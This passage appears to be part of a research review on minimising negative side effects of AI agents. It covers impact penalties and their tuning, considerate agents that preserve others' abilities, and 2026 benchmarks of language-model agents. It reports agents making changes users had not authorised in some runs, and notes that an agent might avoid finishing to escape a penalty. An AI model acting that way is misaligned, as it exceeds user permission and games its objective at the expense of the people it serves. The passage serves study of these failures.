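Saisubramanian and colleagues object that relative reachability may penalise good side effects along with bad ones, because it doesn't account for what people want. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans accept this point about penalties on the size of an impact and give their own example. An AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It can use either of two equally productive reactions, one that releases 1 kg of poison and one that releases 3 kg of oxygen. If λ is high, the system won't run the plant at all. If λ is lower, it will choose the reaction that releases poison, because the poison weighs less.

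One reply, from Rohin Shah and colleagues, is to infer preferences from the initial state. People have usually arranged a room to suit themselves, so an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy floor suggests that somebody has been walking around it. But the agent has to know how the room works to draw that conclusion. Another reply is to choose extra reward functions that reflect what people value, but specifying what people value was the original difficulty. The objection also applies to planners that count changed facts, as Klassen and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.

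A second criticism is that penalties need a rich description of the state. A robot can't detect that it has made a clean rug impossible if its states don't include the rug. Feedback has a similar weakness, and of the methods in the table, only the symbolic ones make it easy to see which terms are missing. Klassen and colleagues hope that learned models will supply more detail, but safety researchers worry about too much detail. In a chaotic world, almost any movement eventually changes the weather, so an agent that tracks such effects incurs a large penalty for everything it does. Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein therefore recommend coarser descriptions. A designer has to include enough detail to capture effects that matter, such as a dirty rug, while leaving out effects as minor as shifting air currents.

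The third criticism is that λ can be hard to tune. Suppose a robot can make a careful delivery with a reward of 10 and an impact of 3, make a careless one with a reward of 19 and an impact of 6, or stay put, which scores zero on both. It will be careful only if λ is between 3 and about 3.3. If the designer first sets λ to 4, the robot doesn't move, and if the designer then lowers it to 2, the robot makes the careless delivery. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans warn that tuning λ can jump straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour like this. If the robot instead minimised its impact within a slack on the whole task, any slack from 9 up to just under 19 would produce the careful delivery. With other numbers, the advantage of using slack could be much smaller.

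*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but adjusts λ while the agent is running instead of fixing it in advance, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Slack limits the loss on the task, so an owner who wants both limits would have to combine the two methods.

### What safety researchers say against feedback and task-first planning

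Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, argue that a method has to work the first time an agent acts in the real world, because even a simple task can cause a catastrophe. They criticize the three penalties for needing a learning period first, and they expect other existing methods to fail this requirement too. Methods that rely on feedback after deployment fail it especially clearly, since someone may have to see the harm before the robot can learn to avoid it.

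Saisubramanian and colleagues rule out ranking the task above avoiding side effects when those effects are safety-critical. They defend their focus on lesser harms on the grounds that developers generally test for catastrophic failures before deployment, while lesser harms are more frequent and often overlooked. This defence is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner but much weaker for a system whose abilities its developers can't fully test.

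The better an agent predicts the distant results of its actions, the more impact it finds in each action, and the more a penalty on impact encourages it to do nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans don't want to limit prediction, because an agent needs it to avoid harm. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, averaged over all other disturbances, so that random changes in the weather would largely cancel out. They knew of no method that did this at the time.

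Schimpf and Fluri add that the three penalties assume a fully observable world and don't distinguish good large impacts from bad ones. For example, an agent might need to have a large impact to stop a dangerous system. They ran no experiments to support their case. But neither group has a method that meets their requirements.

### Considering other people's abilities

Relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and future tasks all measure what the acting agent can still do, so they can miss harm to someone with different abilities. Klassen and colleagues' planner instead checks whether other agents can still reach their goals, and members of the same group applied this idea to reinforcement learning at about the same time. Amodei and colleagues had already suggested that avoiding side effects is a proxy for not harming others' interests, so the idea comes from both planning and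 AI safety research.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, give the agent an extra reward when it finishes:

α₁ × its own reward + γ × α₂ × F(s′)

Here s′ is the final state, and F estimates how well others will do from there. F can be their average expected return, the return of whoever is worst off, or an average that gives no credit for improving on the initial state. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". Without discounting, the simplest future-task method is a special case in which the acting agent is the only agent considered.

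They tested the average version in a simulated kitchen. The table gives the extra steps for the cook and then for the next person, compared with each doing their own task from the initial state:

| Scenario | Ignores others | Considers its own future tasks | Considers the next person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the fridge | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Cleaning up peanuts | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
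| Putting back the salt | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Preheating the oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the peanut scenario, the next person has an allergy, so the cook has to disinfect the kitchen rather than just clean it. In the salt scenario, a tall cook that considers only its own future puts the salt on a shelf that a shorter person takes longer to reach.

The cook knew exactly what the next person needed, but a real robot rarely would. The comparison method also left out the baseline that Krakovna and colleagues recommend. The results therefore show why it matters whose abilities an agent preserves, but not how well a robot could learn what those abilities are.

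More consideration isn't always better. In a workshop with a single key, a moderately considerate agent gave up little reward to return the key. When a higher α₂ made it more considerate, it also carried materials for the next agent, and the two agents' average reward fell. In another test, an agent that gave great weight to a neighbour's garden built a fence around it at a cost of 50, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

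Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also point out that an agent might avoid finishing to escape the penalty for what it has done to others. They prove that this can't happen with the average version if there is no discounting, every step has a cost and some policy is certain to finish. As in the planning version, they assume that the others act only after the first agent has stopped.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, apply the same approach to agents that must respect people with differing values. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines concern for others with the stepwise baseline from AI safety. Its agent imagines the consequences of an action, compares them with those of doing nothing for one step, and receives a penalty only if the action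 makes things worse.

### The same questions for language-model agents

Agents built on language models now send messages, edit files and change calendars, so researchers have begun to measure their side effects directly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and counted changes the user had not authorised. Such changes occurred in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of runs that achieved the goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but it still averaged 8.4 per cent on unambiguous tasks with other kinds of trap.

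This test defines harm by what the user permits, much as Zhang, Durfee and Singh do when they lock features. It therefore avoids penalising changes the user wanted, but someone has to write down the limits of that permission for each task.

*AM-Bench* (2026) measures how agents respond to incomplete or ambiguous instructions. Missing or ambiguous goals reduced completion by 57.2 percentage points, partly because many agents stopped to ask for information. Missing or ambiguous constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73 points. The agents were more likely to stop when they couldn't continue than when continuing might do harm.

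Training may help, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that research on language-model agents has mostly looked for side effects during evaluation. In its experiments, none of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when the request was ambiguous. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's robot doesn't have to learn when to ask, because its planner has a built-in rule for asking.
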